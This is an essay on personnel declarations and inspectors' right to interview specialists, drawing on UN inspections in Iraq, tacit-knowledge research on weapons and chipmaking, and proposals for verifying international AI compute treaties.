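# Personnel declarations and the right to interview specialists in arms-control verification

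## What personnel declarations and interview rights are

Personnel declarations and interview rights are arms-control verification tools that deal with people instead of places. A state that makes a personnel declaration gives inspectors a list of the specialists in a weapons programme. An interview right lets inspectors question those specialists. Inspectors relied on both in Iraq, and some researchers now propose interviews for agreements that would limit artificial intelligence.

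On 27 January 2003, an Iraqi whom UN inspectors had asked to interview in private came to the Al Hayat Hotel in Baghdad with an Iraqi official. He insisted on having a witness in the room, so the private interview did not take place. Another appointment failed the next day for the same reason. The inspectors worked for the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which inspected Iraq in 2002 and 2003. By the time of these appointments, UNMOVIC had asked to interview 16 Iraqis in private, according to a 28 January press statement from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate (IAEA 2003), or 13, according to UN News' *Planned interview with Iraqi cancelled as inspections continue, UN says*. It had not yet held any private interviews.

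### Checking what a state declares

Verification usually starts with a state's own declaration. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), states declare how much nuclear material they have and where they keep it. Inspectors then visit the declared sites, measure the material, check the layout of the buildings and keep the sites under surveillance. Some agreements extend the declaration to certain non-nuclear sites, such as neighbouring ones.

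Inspections at declared sites test whether the declared items are as the state described them. A state that means to cheat will leave the important items off the list, and measurements at declared sites will not reveal them. Items that no longer exist cause a related problem. Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, described an example to the UN Security Council (Blix (2003), in *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*). An Iraqi document suggested that some 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were unaccounted for. Iraq maintained that it had destroyed chemical items on its own in the summer of 1991, but it had no good evidence of this. It proposed technical methods for estimating how much anthrax and nerve-agent precursor it had disposed of, but UNMOVIC's experts were not very hopeful about measuring material poured into the ground years earlier. Documents and testimony from the staff who did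 the work still seemed necessary.

Two days before the briefing, Iraq had sent UNMOVIC the names of 83 people who took part in destroying chemical items. Blix welcomed the list and hoped for a similar one covering biological items.

That letter was a narrow personnel declaration. In a full one, a state gives inspectors a list of the people who work or worked in a controlled activity, with their roles and workplaces. The most important people on the list are the key personnel, the specialists without whom the programme could not run. A state can leave people off the list, just as it can fail to declare a building. But people know their former colleagues, so inspectors who can question those on the list can ask them who is missing.

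Inspectors need an interview right, the legal power to question named people under stated conditions of place, privacy and recording. In a private interview, no representative of the interviewee's government is present. A minder is a government representative who sits in on an interview or accompanies inspectors on their rounds. Iraq often sent as many as five minders for each inspector until January 2003, when it agreed to keep the ratio to about one to one.

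### The terms of an interview

The usefulness of an interview right depends heavily on its terms. The same questions arise wherever inspectors want to interview people: whom they may call, who chooses the place, whether a minder attends, whether anyone records the conversation, whether the person may refuse, whether the family may travel too, and what protection the person gets afterwards.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) points out that the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex gives inspectors the right to interview facility personnel. On a plain reading, this right covers staff at the site under inspection, but it does little to help inspectors interview an engineer who left two years ago for an undeclared site. Inspectors could interview more people if they had the right to summon anyone listed in a personnel declaration, and more still if they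 could summon anyone at all.

Disagreement over where to hold interviews delayed them in Iraq. In December 2002 the scientist Kadhem Mojbil refused to meet inspectors at their Baghdad headquarters, which he compared to the American detention camp at Guantanamo, and talked to them at the Rashid hotel instead (his account is in Dawn's *Scientist refuses to be quizzed by inspectors*, 2002). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends neutral places and safety guarantees. An interview abroad gives the witness more protection, since it keeps them out of the government's reach for the length of the trip.

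Whether to allow minders is a harder question, because there are reasonable arguments for them. Inspectors can stray into secrets unrelated to the treaty or bully a witness, and Scher would let a researcher's home country oversee interviews to guard against misconduct. But a minder who is there to restrain the inspectors also inhibits the witness. In January 2003, an expert at the al-Rimah factory in Mosul declined to see nuclear inspectors alone, then spoke to them for two hours and forty minutes with an Iraqi monitor present. Dawn's *Scientists refuse to meet UN in private* (2003) reports the Iraqi foreign ministry's claim that he answered every question. That may be true, but the inspectors had no way to learn what he would have said without the monitor.

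A tape recording protects a witness against misquotation, and several Iraqis would talk only if they could make one. But it also lets the witness prove to his own government that he revealed nothing, so the government can ask for the tape. Blix told the Council that interviews with no third party and no tape recording "would provide the greatest credibility".

In Iraq, people could refuse an interview, at least formally. UN News reported in *As Security Council hears update of Iraq arms probe* that one senior scientist arrived for his appointment alone and still declined to be interviewed on UNMOVIC's terms. It is hard to decide what a refusal means. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) observe in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a treaty can treat a party's failure to cooperate as a procedural breach in itself, and that inspectors may presume a real violation behind it, as happens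 in nuclear non-proliferation. Applied to interviews, that rule makes the state answerable for its citizens' refusals and so gives it a reason to press them to attend, presumably well rehearsed. If the state is not answerable, it can hide behind refusals that it arranged itself. No wording removes this difficulty, though a treaty could attribute a single refusal to the person and a series of refusals to the government.

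The questions about family and protection are linked because scientists may fear for their relatives as well as themselves. On 23 January 2003 Paul Wolfowitz, the US deputy secretary of defence, said that "multiple sources" indicated that Iraqi scientists who cooperated with UN interviewers would be killed, along with their families. The same day, the head of Iraq's monitoring directorate said that Baghdad was encouraging scientists to talk. MEED's *Iraq preparing to use chemical weapons if attacked* reports both statements. Wolfowitz named no source and spoke for a government building a case against Iraq, so his claim is weak evidence of what Iraq would have done. But scientists could still be afraid without proof of the threat. A trip abroad gives little protection to a scientist whose children stay at home, and a promise of safety that ends when the inspectors leave gives little more.

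### Interviews, whistleblowing, espionage and interrogation

Inspectors can learn what insiders know in other ways, and the differences matter for what a treaty has to provide.

Whistleblowers come forward deliberately, but interviewees may reveal things they didn't intend to disclose. Baker and colleagues expect interviews to work partly through slips and inconsistencies, since people who agree on a lie may struggle to tell it convincingly. Whistleblowing also depends on the witness being able to reach someone. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, note that a determined state might physically or digitally block its employees from contacting a verifying authority, and suggest regular in-person interviews as a way around this. If inspectors interview everyone in a department, an employee with something to report doesn't have to stand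 out by asking for a meeting. Because the employee would then be blowing the whistle during an interview, a treaty that protects whistleblowers but not ordinary interviewees would leave him unsure whether he was protected.

Unlike espionage, an interview right depends on the target state's consent, because the state must let the inspectors in and produce the person. Interviews are therefore weaker against a government that refuses outright, but their results are easier to use. Blix said in his briefing that governments have many sources that inspectors lack, while inspectors must base their reports on evidence that they can examine themselves and present publicly. Baker and colleagues also see a drawback in national intelligence, which third parties find hard to verify. Espionage and interviews can still inform each other. Blix recalled that in 1991 several inspections based on a government's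 information helped to uncover important parts of Iraq's nuclear weapons programme. In 2003 a tip led UNMOVIC to a private home with documents mainly about the laser enrichment of uranium, but other tips led to sites that held nothing forbidden.

The inspectors' right to interview specialists is a claim against the state, which has promised to make people available. It gives inspectors little power over the specialists themselves. In a criminal investigation, police can arrest a suspect, and in many countries a court can punish a witness who refuses to answer. Inspectors have neither power. "I am not a prisoner," Mojbil told reporters after his interview, and legally he had a point. Any pressure on a witness to talk or keep quiet comes mostly from his own government.

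### What a compute treaty would control

The proposals for AI borrow from this history. "Compute" means computing power, and a compute treaty would be an international agreement that limits AI by controlling advanced chips and their use. No such treaty exists, and the people who draft the proposals say the political will is missing.

Developers train a modern AI system by running an enormous calculation that adjusts the numbers inside the model until it performs well. The size of that calculation, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP), is a rough guide to how capable the system will be. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. It would also require any group of chips more powerful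 than 16 H100s to be kept in a declared and monitored facility. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The limits on chips reinforce the limits on training. The draft estimates that 16 H100s running at good efficiency need about a week to do 10^22 operations and about two years to do 10^24. Someone with an undeclared set of that size could reach the lower training threshold but would find the upper one impractical. The drafters care so much about uncounted chips because training time falls roughly in proportion to the number of chips, so 1,600 hidden H100s could in principle cross the upper threshold in about a week.

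Chips are the usual target because the other ingredients of AI, algorithms and data, can be copied and leave little trace. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations used in two leading models took less computing capacity to develop than eight H100s provide, which is too little to detect reliably. This is why some drafts also restrict research and aim their interviews mainly at AI researchers. Large numbers of advanced chips are expensive and come from very few places. Scher and Thiergart would rather track the chips than look for the buildings that house them. A cluster of 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, roughly what 5,500 American homes use, and a state could hide it fairly easily. Several such clusters can also share one training run over a network.

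A fab is a factory that makes computer chips on silicon wafers. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 that matter for AI chips. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC made around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips in 2025. They also report that most AI chips that year came from one family of manufacturing processes that probably only two or three plants could run. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require. China has a smaller supply chain of its own. With so few plants to cover, inspectors could, in principle, follow every new chip from the wafer to a declared data centre.

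A secret fab would undo that arrangement. If inspectors track every new chip, the chips a state hid before the treaty began become less of a problem over time, because their number is fixed and AI chips typically have a useful life of only a few years. A secret fab would keep replenishing that hidden stock with unregistered chips. Scher and Thiergart write that many approaches to verification require secret chip production to be infeasible. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) says that ruling out secret data centres requires monitoring all relevant fabs, and *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) includes monitoring for the construction of new fabs.

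Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, judge that covert fabs cannot make frontier AI chips today because the plants are too large and complex to build in secret, and they expect this to hold for some years. It will become less true as algorithms improve, because a dangerous system will need less computing power and a smaller, cruder fab will be enough. Even then, they argue, a hidden fab would be easier to find than the hidden data centres it supplied, so the search for data centres would fail first. Current figures support this argument. Of an estimated 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world, researchers have traced 15.7 million to an owning company, and between hundreds of thousands and millions have no known owner. A government that wanted to cheat in the first years of a treaty would do better to hide chips it already had than to build a fab.

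So the secret fab is the main gap in a treaty meant to last for decades, though less so in its first years. It is also the gap that interviews suit best. A small data centre has few staff to interview, as Koopmanschap and Barten note of small facilities in general, but a fab needs many. Cheating inside a declared fab would also involve many people. A person with experience in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people in the company would normally know about a change to an existing chip's design. Scher and colleagues consider extending their monitoring of researchers to chip engineers, but think it cheaper to watch the companies, because a small group of rogue individuals could hardly build a fab. That reasoning covers rogue individuals, but a state could order experienced engineers out of a declared fab and into a hidden one, and the company's records might show only that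 they had resigned. Inspectors with a list of those engineers and the right to question them could ask where they had gone.

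## Knowledge that is not written down and why inspectors question people

An engineer who leaves a declared fab for a hidden one matters to inspectors only if he brings something the hidden fab could not easily get elsewhere. The case for tracking and questioning specialists assumes that he does. The argument is that building a weapon or an advanced chip takes skill that documents do not fully convey, and that a limited number of people have this skill. Inspectors who know where those people work, and who can question them, can therefore learn what a state is able to do and what it has already done.

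That conclusion combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that a weapons programme without skilled people will fail or take much longer. If so, a personnel declaration is useful because it shows where a state's capacity lies. The second is that questioning people reveals a hidden programme, and the value of an interview right depends on this. Either claim could be true without the other. A country's best bomb designer may be too loyal and well rehearsed to tell inspectors anything useful, while a driver with no technical training may remember deliveries to an undeclared building.

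Scholars use the term tacit knowledge for skills that people learn through practice and personal contact and that documents do not fully convey. Riding a bicycle is the usual example. Michael Polanyi, a chemist, developed the idea in mid-twentieth-century Britain. Dennis (2013) quotes his summary of it, "we can know more than we can tell", in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*.

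### Evidence from nuclear weapons design

The best-known evidence that weapons work needs unwritten skill comes from a 1995 study by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, which is also a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). They interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, including bomb designers and the computing experts who supported them. American designers simulated explosions with programs of 100,000 to a million lines, but said even these left out important physics. A prediction within 25 per cent of the measured explosive yield counted as "pretty good".

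The designers filled the gap with what they called judgment, a feel for which parts of a program to trust and how a small change would affect the weapon. A newcomer with a suitable physics background needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to finish learning the job. One designer tried to put this knowledge into a classified textbook but couldn't. Designers also had to use judgment during production. In the late 1980s, those at the Livermore laboratory in California handled 150 to 200 queries a month for each weapon system about parts with nicks or scratches, deciding case by case whether the damage mattered.

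Few people could do this work. One interviewee counted about fifty good designers in the United States in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976.

Some of these witnesses opposed a ban on nuclear tests, and a designer who says that nothing can replace tests and experienced people is also defending his job. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this, but reply that the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of judgment, and neither did the computing experts, who might have gained from denying it. A second weakness, which is harder to answer, is that most interviewees had worked on compact, highly refined weapons with little margin for error, whereas a cruder bomb tolerates more error.

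The history of early bomb programmes shows, independently of what the designers say, that building a bomb takes more than theory. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would direct the Los Alamos laboratory, thought that about six people could solve the bomb's theoretical problems. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of around 3,000, largely because practical jobs such as casting explosives and shaping plutonium proved much harder than the physicists had expected.

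The Soviet Union then tried to copy the American bomb from documents. Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist who spied for Moscow, supplied a detailed diagram and description of the plutonium bomb. The Soviet team still needed four years, slightly longer than the original project, and its leader, Yuli Khariton, recalled that the documents had not substantially reduced the experimental work. Britain had documents and more than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, but it still took five years. A 1944 plan gave Britain's atomic research establishment fewer than 400 staff, and by 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers.

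Both countries also had to produce their own plutonium, so it is hard to tell how much of this delay came from missing skill. Livermore did not have that problem because it could draw on American stocks. It also had Los Alamos's data, yet its first two bombs, in 1953, fizzled, one so badly that the tower holding it stayed up. Inexperience was only part of the explanation, because Livermore had deliberately tried a new kind of core. These cases support the view that documents are not enough, but they do not show how many years an experienced team saves.

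### Evidence from biological programmes

Biological work may depend even more on manual skill, because living organisms react to small differences in handling. *Restricted Science* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye, 2014) describes an experiment at the J. Craig Venter Institute, an American research centre whose scientists transplanted a whole bacterial genome into a cell. Two researchers worked side by side with the same reagents. The expert got 2,000 successful transplants and her colleague got 20, although he thought he was pipetting exactly as she did. Transplantation had failed routinely for two years, but the published paper on the transplants covered the difficulty in two sentences.

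That was a civilian laboratory, and the comparison is one scientist's recollection, but the weapons record is consistent with it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye report that the Soviet Union took 20 years to develop a plague strain resistant to antibiotics. Scaling up its anthrax and smallpox weapons took about five years, and the scientists who had designed the original strains had to take part. Vogel, in *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, studied a former production plant in Kazakhstan and found that money, recipes and equipment were not enough to produce a usable weapon without the staff's accumulated experience.

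Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, concluded from past programmes that gathering the necessary information and expertise does not guarantee success. Her 2014 book of the same title, based on archives and interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists, treats organisation as an obstacle alongside expertise. A list of names is therefore a poor measure of capacity. Inspectors would also want to know who works with whom, since a team that moves together probably has more usable skill than the same people hired separately.

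The second step of the argument, that only a limited number of people have the skill, also needs qualifying. The names of fifty bomb designers would fit on one page, but the Soviet biological programme employed about 65,000 scientists, engineers and technicians at 40 to 50 facilities, according to Smithson (2025), in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*. A declaration naming all of them would give inspectors little help in identifying who was indispensable.

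### Chipmaking and the Shenzhen prototype

People also take chipmaking skills with them when they change jobs, and companies have struggled to prevent this. In 2019 the lithography firm ASML won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer whom it accused of stealing trade secrets. He filed for bankruptcy and, according to court documents, continues to operate in Beijing with Chinese government support. The case is an imperfect example of tacit knowledge, because trade secrets can be files as well as skills, but it shows that winning in court may not stop people from using what they know after they leave.

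In December 2025, Reuters reported a larger transfer in *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power*. Two people with knowledge of the project said that former ASML engineers had built a prototype extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine in a secure laboratory in Shenzhen. EUV machines fire lasers at molten tin to produce light of very short wavelength, which prints the fine circuits of the most advanced chips. The prototype, completed in early 2025, could generate the light but had not made a working chip. The sources said that copying ASML's machines would have been nearly impossible without the former ASML engineers.

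The project hid its recruits' identities. One recruit received an identity card in a false name with his signing bonus, and once inside he recognised former ASML colleagues who were also using aliases. A second source confirmed the false cards. The recruits included recently retired engineers born in China, who had the knowledge and faced fewer professional constraints than current employees. Bonuses in the wider recruitment drive started at 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000).

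These accounts are anonymous, and the Chinese authorities did not respond to Reuters. If accurate, they support the bottleneck claim, because Beijing paid heavily for experience and treated the engineers' identities as a secret worth protecting. The recruiting also began long before there was a machine for inspectors to find. Two ASML employees said that Huawei, the Chinese electronics company coordinating the effort, had been approaching them since at least 2020. An inspectorate that tracked such people could have had about five years' warning, provided it could identify them by something more reliable than the names on their identity cards.

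But experienced people have not been enough. The government wanted working chips from the prototype by 2028, and people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Reuters still described it as years from production in mid-2026, and in August James called it a prototype that had produced no chips (*Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, 2026). In October Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China is developing its own EUV lithography, according to WinFuture (*Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie*, 2026). That month, experts responding to a different project, a start-up's prototype light source, doubted that China could build a viable machine within the next decade, according to Jo (*China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, 2026).

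A large part of the problem is that the Shenzhen team has struggled to obtain optics comparable to those the German firm Zeiss makes for ASML. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* that even China's flagship machine for the older deep-ultraviolet method uses Zeiss lenses. Inspectors who tracked only people would therefore misjudge how close the project was to making chips.

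### Rebuilding the knowledge from documents and money

The Soviet bomb is evidence both for and against the argument. Khariton's team succeeded without anyone from Los Alamos, and China's designers also had no colleagues from an earlier successful programme. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that the first tests of all the later national programmes seem to have worked, which counts against the view that experience is indispensable.

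Dennis seems right that missing tacit knowledge slows a programme without stopping it. The programme fails more often in its early stages, costs more and takes longer. Pakistan reportedly received a proven Chinese bomb design and still needed several years to master it. Such a delay may be enough for an inspectorate, but only if someone detects the programme in the meantime.

Over time, manufacturers also build skill into equipment. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA that once depended on one technician in each laboratory with "golden hands". Laboratories now buy a machine for it. Iraq tried to develop a nuclear weapon this way, buying furnaces, presses, high-speed instruments and relevant software abroad. Its programme began in the mid-1970s but had not produced a bomb by 1991. MacKenzie and Spinardi quote an assessment that the lack of skilled personnel was Iraq's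 "nuclear Achilles heel", although an Israeli air raid in 1981 had also pushed Iraq onto a more difficult path.

An EUV machine is an extreme case of skill built into equipment. A chipmaker that buys one needs only people who can run it, but a state that can't buy one needs people who can develop the technology, which took ASML nearly two decades to bring from a first prototype to commercial production. So a treaty that tightly controlled equipment would make experienced people more valuable to a cheater, and tracking them more useful to inspectors.

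China already knows that the machine can work, an advantage ASML lacked. The early Soviet bomb-makers had the same advantage after Hiroshima. Money can buy many of the remaining steps, but mostly by paying people. Britain hired thousands of staff to make up for what its Los Alamos veterans did not know, and each extra recruit is another person who could talk about the work.

### What a specialist can reveal

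Recruits may not know enough to be worth questioning. Smithson writes that newcomers to the Soviet biological programme started on apparently ordinary research into viruses or bacteria. At the second level of secrecy, officials told them that the work was purely defensive. They learned that it was offensive only at the third level, and few ever knew everything that went on in their own institute. A scientist at the second level could therefore have honestly told an inspector that his work was defensive.

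He could also have told the inspector about the unusual security at nearby buildings and the odd rule against talking to scientists in neighbouring laboratories. Newcomers noticed both, and many suspected a military purpose. Questions about working conditions might therefore reveal more than a direct question about weapons, since a witness can answer them truthfully without knowing the programme's purpose.

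Senior staff could say far more. Ken Alibek was deputy director of Biopreparat, the Soviet programme's civilian cover organisation, before he fled to the United States with his family in 1992. He says in *Biohazard* that his debriefings gave American officials their "first comprehensive picture" of Biopreparat's activities. His case shows that an insider can know a great deal. But he spoke after leaving his government's reach, so it is much weaker evidence of what he would have told inspectors at home. Iraq is a closer test. Smithson credits the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which worked with the IAEA to disarm Iraq from 1991 to 1998, with exposing a biological programme that Iraq had worked hard to hide, though interviews were only one of UNSCOM's methods.

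The most senior people aren't always the best ones to interview. In 2011 two university teams ran experiments on H5N1 bird flu, and an American advisory board had to judge whether publishing the work would help terrorists. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye report that the board interviewed the lead authors and outside influenza experts, but none of the scientists and technicians who did the laboratory work. Important details about how hard the work had been emerged only after the board made its recommendation. The two scholars want future reviewers to question bench staff face to face. Arms inspectors have a similar reason to do so, since a director who knows a programme's purpose may know less than the technicians about whether it works.

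The Shenzhen project also keeps its teams apart, and few people inside Huawei know its full scope. Yet a handful of sources could describe the prototype's size, condition, target dates and main technical weakness. Because these sources chose to speak, and did so anonymously, their accounts are better evidence that information can get out of a compartmentalized project than that formal interviews would work.

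### Whether AI can replace experience

The worry that technology will make experts unnecessary predates today's AI systems. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* examined a common fear that easier genetic engineering would "de-skill" biology and open it to people with bad intentions, and found several "myths" in the debate. AI gives the worry more force. A system that can read the technical literature, suggest why an experiment failed and write simulation software can give a novice some of the help that once had to come from a senior colleague. It may also learn from records that no human would have time to study.

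The lithography project offers some indirect evidence on this from 2025 and 2026. Although China has strong AI developers, in March 2025 the Changchun institute that worked on the prototype's optics was advertising "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers with doctorates, along with grants of up to 4 million yuan. It presumably would not have done so if software could supply the same expertise. The prototype had produced no chips by August 2026, which suggests that AI had not removed the main obstacles by then either. But several of those obstacles are physical parts, and the 2025 hiring reflects what AI could do at the time. AI has improved quickly since, so neither fact is much of a guide to the next few years.

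The project also suggests that veterans may be needed less in future. According to Reuters, around 100 recent graduates take lithography components apart and put them back together while a camera at each desk films the work. The films record some of the hand skill involved and could help train other workers and perhaps an AI system. Recordings and data may replace veterans' skill more easily in chipmaking than in laboratory biology, because machines already do most of the handling in a fab and produce large amounts of data as they run.

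If AI replaces experience, personnel declarations will probably lose their value before interviews do. A list of former ASML engineers would miss a project staffed by novices with good software. The novices would still know what they had assembled and where, and inspectors could ask them. Interviews would lose most of their value only if machines also did the physical work, leaving very few people in the building.

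## Interviewing Iraq's weapons scientists, 1991 to 1998

UNSCOM and the IAEA questioned Iraqi weapons scientists for more than seven years. The Iraqi government at first denied most of what those scientists had done. Iraq had invaded Kuwait in 1990, lost the Gulf War that followed and accepted inspection as a condition of the ceasefire. The inspectors had sweeping rights over places almost from the start, but their rights over people were much vaguer until the UN Security Council spelled them out in 1997.

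### What the Security Council granted

The UN Security Council set the ceasefire terms in resolution 687 of 3 April 1991. Iraq had 15 days to declare the location, amount and type of all its banned weapons and related items, according to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*. It did not have to name anyone who had worked on them, so the inspectors had no list of people to correct. They could correct Iraq's list of places, though, because the resolution let UNSCOM designate "other locations" for inspection, as Smithson points out in *Annotation for Germ Gambits*.

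The right to question people came a month later, in an exchange of letters between the UN secretary-general and Iraq's foreign minister. Tucker (1996), a former UNSCOM inspector, writes in *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment* that Iraq first rejected the terms and gave in only under heavy pressure, including an implied threat of renewed war. In the text published by the United Nations (1991), the clause that lets inspectors copy records and photograph equipment ends with the words "and to conduct interviews". The letters did not specify whom inspectors could interview, where, or whether anyone else could attend. Stephen Black, who worked at UNSCOM's headquarters, writes in the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Iraq A New Approach* (2002) that Iraq was allowed an observer at interviews. Iraqi minders therefore had a right to attend from the beginning.

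The Council passed resolution 707 in August 1991, after inspectors had caught Iraq hiding nuclear equipment. It demanded full disclosure, immediate access to records and an end to concealment. It also required Iraq to answer the inspectors' questions fully and promptly, a duty that fell on the government and not on individual scientists.

In October the Council approved plans for long-term monitoring in resolution 715. Tucker says that later resolutions confirmed all the rights in the May letters, so the right to interview carried over. The provision on personnel that UNSCOM highlights from its own plan concerns the inspectors themselves, whom Iraq had to accept unconditionally. Iraq called the plans unlawful and did not formally accept resolution 715 until 26 November 1993, and UNSCOM could not start its monitoring plan before then, according to the United Nations (1994).

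In June 1997 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 1115, which included a separate provision on interviews. It demanded that Iraq give "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access" to any officials "and other persons under the authority of the Iraqi Government" whom UNSCOM wished to interview. The Council also asked UNSCOM's chairman to report on whether Iraq complied, and suspended its regular reviews of sanctions until the next report. In October the Council repeated the demand in resolution 1134 and threatened to bar obstructive officials from travelling abroad, but five members abstained, including China, France and Russia, according to *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, a chapter of the British inquiry into the Iraq war. The Council imposed the travel ban in November, after Iraq barred American inspectors from their work (United Nations, 1997).

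The Security Council's 1997 wording established that inspectors could ask to interview anyone under the Iraqi government's authority. Because the weapons industry was state-run, that included nearly everyone of interest. The Council did not set terms on privacy, place or recording until 2002.

### The car park in Baghdad

The first serious dispute over names came in September 1991, during the IAEA's sixth inspection. Garry Dillon, who later led the IAEA's Iraq team, describes it in the Carnegie Endowment collection. The inspectors found a cache of technical documents in a Baghdad building. Iraqi officials held the team there for five hours, took the documents, removed those they did not want seen and later returned the rest. The next day the team found a second cache at another complex and refused to hand it over. Soldiers kept the inspectors in the car park for four days. According to Tucker,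 the papers and microfilm concerned nuclear weapon design, and the Iraqis told the team it could leave if it left the material behind.

The papers also included staff records of the weapons programme, which Iraq code-named Petrochemical 3. These gave the inspectors something close to a personnel declaration, which the Council had never asked for. Iraqi officials objected that a list of their scientists could reach Israeli or American intelligence and that the people on it might then be murdered. The Washington Institute notes that the Security Council's president insisted that Iraq release the team with all the documents. Iraq gave way after agreeing with the inspectors on a joint inventory.

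Iraq's objection to naming its personnel may have been sincere. Governments had lent the inspectors to the UN, and names given to inspectors could reach those governments. But inspectors could also use a list of names to decide whom to question and to learn who had worked for whom, so Iraq had a reason to withhold it even if nobody was in danger. An outsider could not tell the two motives apart, and a state that wants to refuse a personnel declaration can always cite the danger to its personnel.

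Dillon thinks the standoff changed Iraq's behaviour. He writes that Iraq's cooperation on nuclear matters was "essentially adequate" from late 1991 until August 1998, perhaps because Iraq saw that it could no longer deny the programme's purpose.

### How the interviews worked

UNSCOM listed interviews with weapons personnel as one of its five main methods. The others were analysing Iraq's declarations, inspecting sites, obtaining documents and asking other governments for information. Some interviews happened during surprise visits, when the team ordered plant workers to stay until the search was over and questioned them on the spot. Others took place in conference rooms, where Black recalls teams interviewing soldiers, scientists, engineers, factory managers, finance officers and senior officials.

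Tucker reports that Iraq usually let inspectors interview only a few senior engineers and technicians at each facility. Minders stopped workers from answering, or pressed those who spoke English to go through an interpreter. Officials who had spoken fluent English on other days also used interpreters, which gave them time to think. The minders videotaped every interview, which Tucker thought made workers less willing to speak freely. Terence Taylor, a former chief inspector writing in the Carnegie Endowment volume, adds that Iraq several times refused access to key people altogether. He wanted future inspectors to see people at their normal place of work and not only in "set-piece interviews".

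In the conference-room sessions, inspectors often questioned several Iraqis together, so each could hear the others' answers and fit his own to them. This made it hard to compare independent accounts of the same event, which is the simplest way to test a story.

UNSCOM's questioners interviewed the same people repeatedly over several years and, in Tucker's phrase, "hammered away" at contradictions among their statements, or between their statements and what foreign suppliers had reported selling to Iraq. Iraqi officials had been carefully coached, but Tucker says they sometimes let slip something significant. He gives no example, so it is hard to know how much UNSCOM learned this way.

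The Iraqis also learned from the inspectors' questions. In the early years they worked out how much the inspectors knew and confessed to about that much. Tucker observes that Iraq's declarations increasingly resembled Western intelligence assessments because Iraq was giving the inspectors' own information back to them. The agencies responded by withholding some of what they knew. A questioner who holds back an invoice can find out whether the witness will lie about it, instead of learning only how the witness explains it.

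UNSCOM needed secrecy to hold information back from Iraq, but it was bad at keeping secrets. Iraqi agents bugged the inspectors' hotel rooms, offices and conference rooms. General Hussein Kamel, the head of Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan in August 1995. When UNSCOM's chairman came to meet him, Kamel recognised the chairman's interpreter as an agent he had planted himself. Even when an Iraqi scientist spoke frankly with no minder present, Iraqi agents might have been listening.

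Staffing put the inspectors at a further disadvantage. Governments lent most of them for short missions, often about two weeks long, and each team broke up after writing its report. Their Iraqi counterparts stayed in place for years and knew what earlier teams had asked. Tucker says that inspectors who returned repeatedly were especially valuable, and that the best chief inspectors were somewhat like sceptical trial lawyers.

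### The biological programme

In April 1991 Iraq declared that it had no biological weapons programme. That August, UNSCOM's first biological team went to the research laboratory at Salman Pak. Two weeks earlier the Iraqis had pulled down the buildings that had housed fermenters and an aerosol test chamber, bulldozed the ground and burned reams of documents. The inspectors therefore depended heavily on what people told them.

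Rihab Taha, a British-trained microbiologist who had run much of the work, was the main person inspectors had to question. She and her colleagues now admitted to some military research but described it as small and defensive. Iraq said ten scientists had been involved.

UNSCOM doubted Iraq's figure of ten staff because the people named were either top officials or technical workers, with hardly any middle managers. A real organisation has people who pass instructions down and results up, so the inspectors deduced that Iraq was hiding many of its senior scientists. They eventually established that more than 150 scientists and senior technicians had worked on the programme. This is probably the best evidence from Iraq that a false personnel declaration can be useful to inspectors, since it is hard to leave out most of a programme's staff and still make the rest look like a functioning programme.

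Another dispute concerned Al Hakam, a fermentation plant in the desert about 80 kilometres southwest of Baghdad. Iraq said the plant made animal feed and a bacterial pesticide. But its spray drier could produce particles too small to settle on crops and about the right size for people to breathe deep into their lungs. The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq* identifies Nasir Hindawi as a former head of the programme. He told CNN in 2003 that he had been instructed to call the plant peaceful, and added that "the inspectors were not fooled".

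His second remark is too generous. Tucker reports that many inspectors had concluded that Al Hakam could not have made weapons, because it lacked the safety barriers a Western plant would need to protect its workers. The Iraqis had accepted the risk, and later admitted producing thousands of litres of anthrax spores and botulinum toxin there. The inspectors had examined the right building but misjudged it, a mistake that a frank technician could have quickly corrected.

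The breakthrough came from shipping records. Western suppliers told UNSCOM that in 1988 alone Iraq had imported nearly 39 tons of growth media, the nutrient mixtures in which biologists grow bacteria. UNSCOM could account for only 22 tons. When it asked about the other 17, Iraqi officials said the material was for medical tests and had gone to four regional clinics, all of which had burned down in riots after the war.

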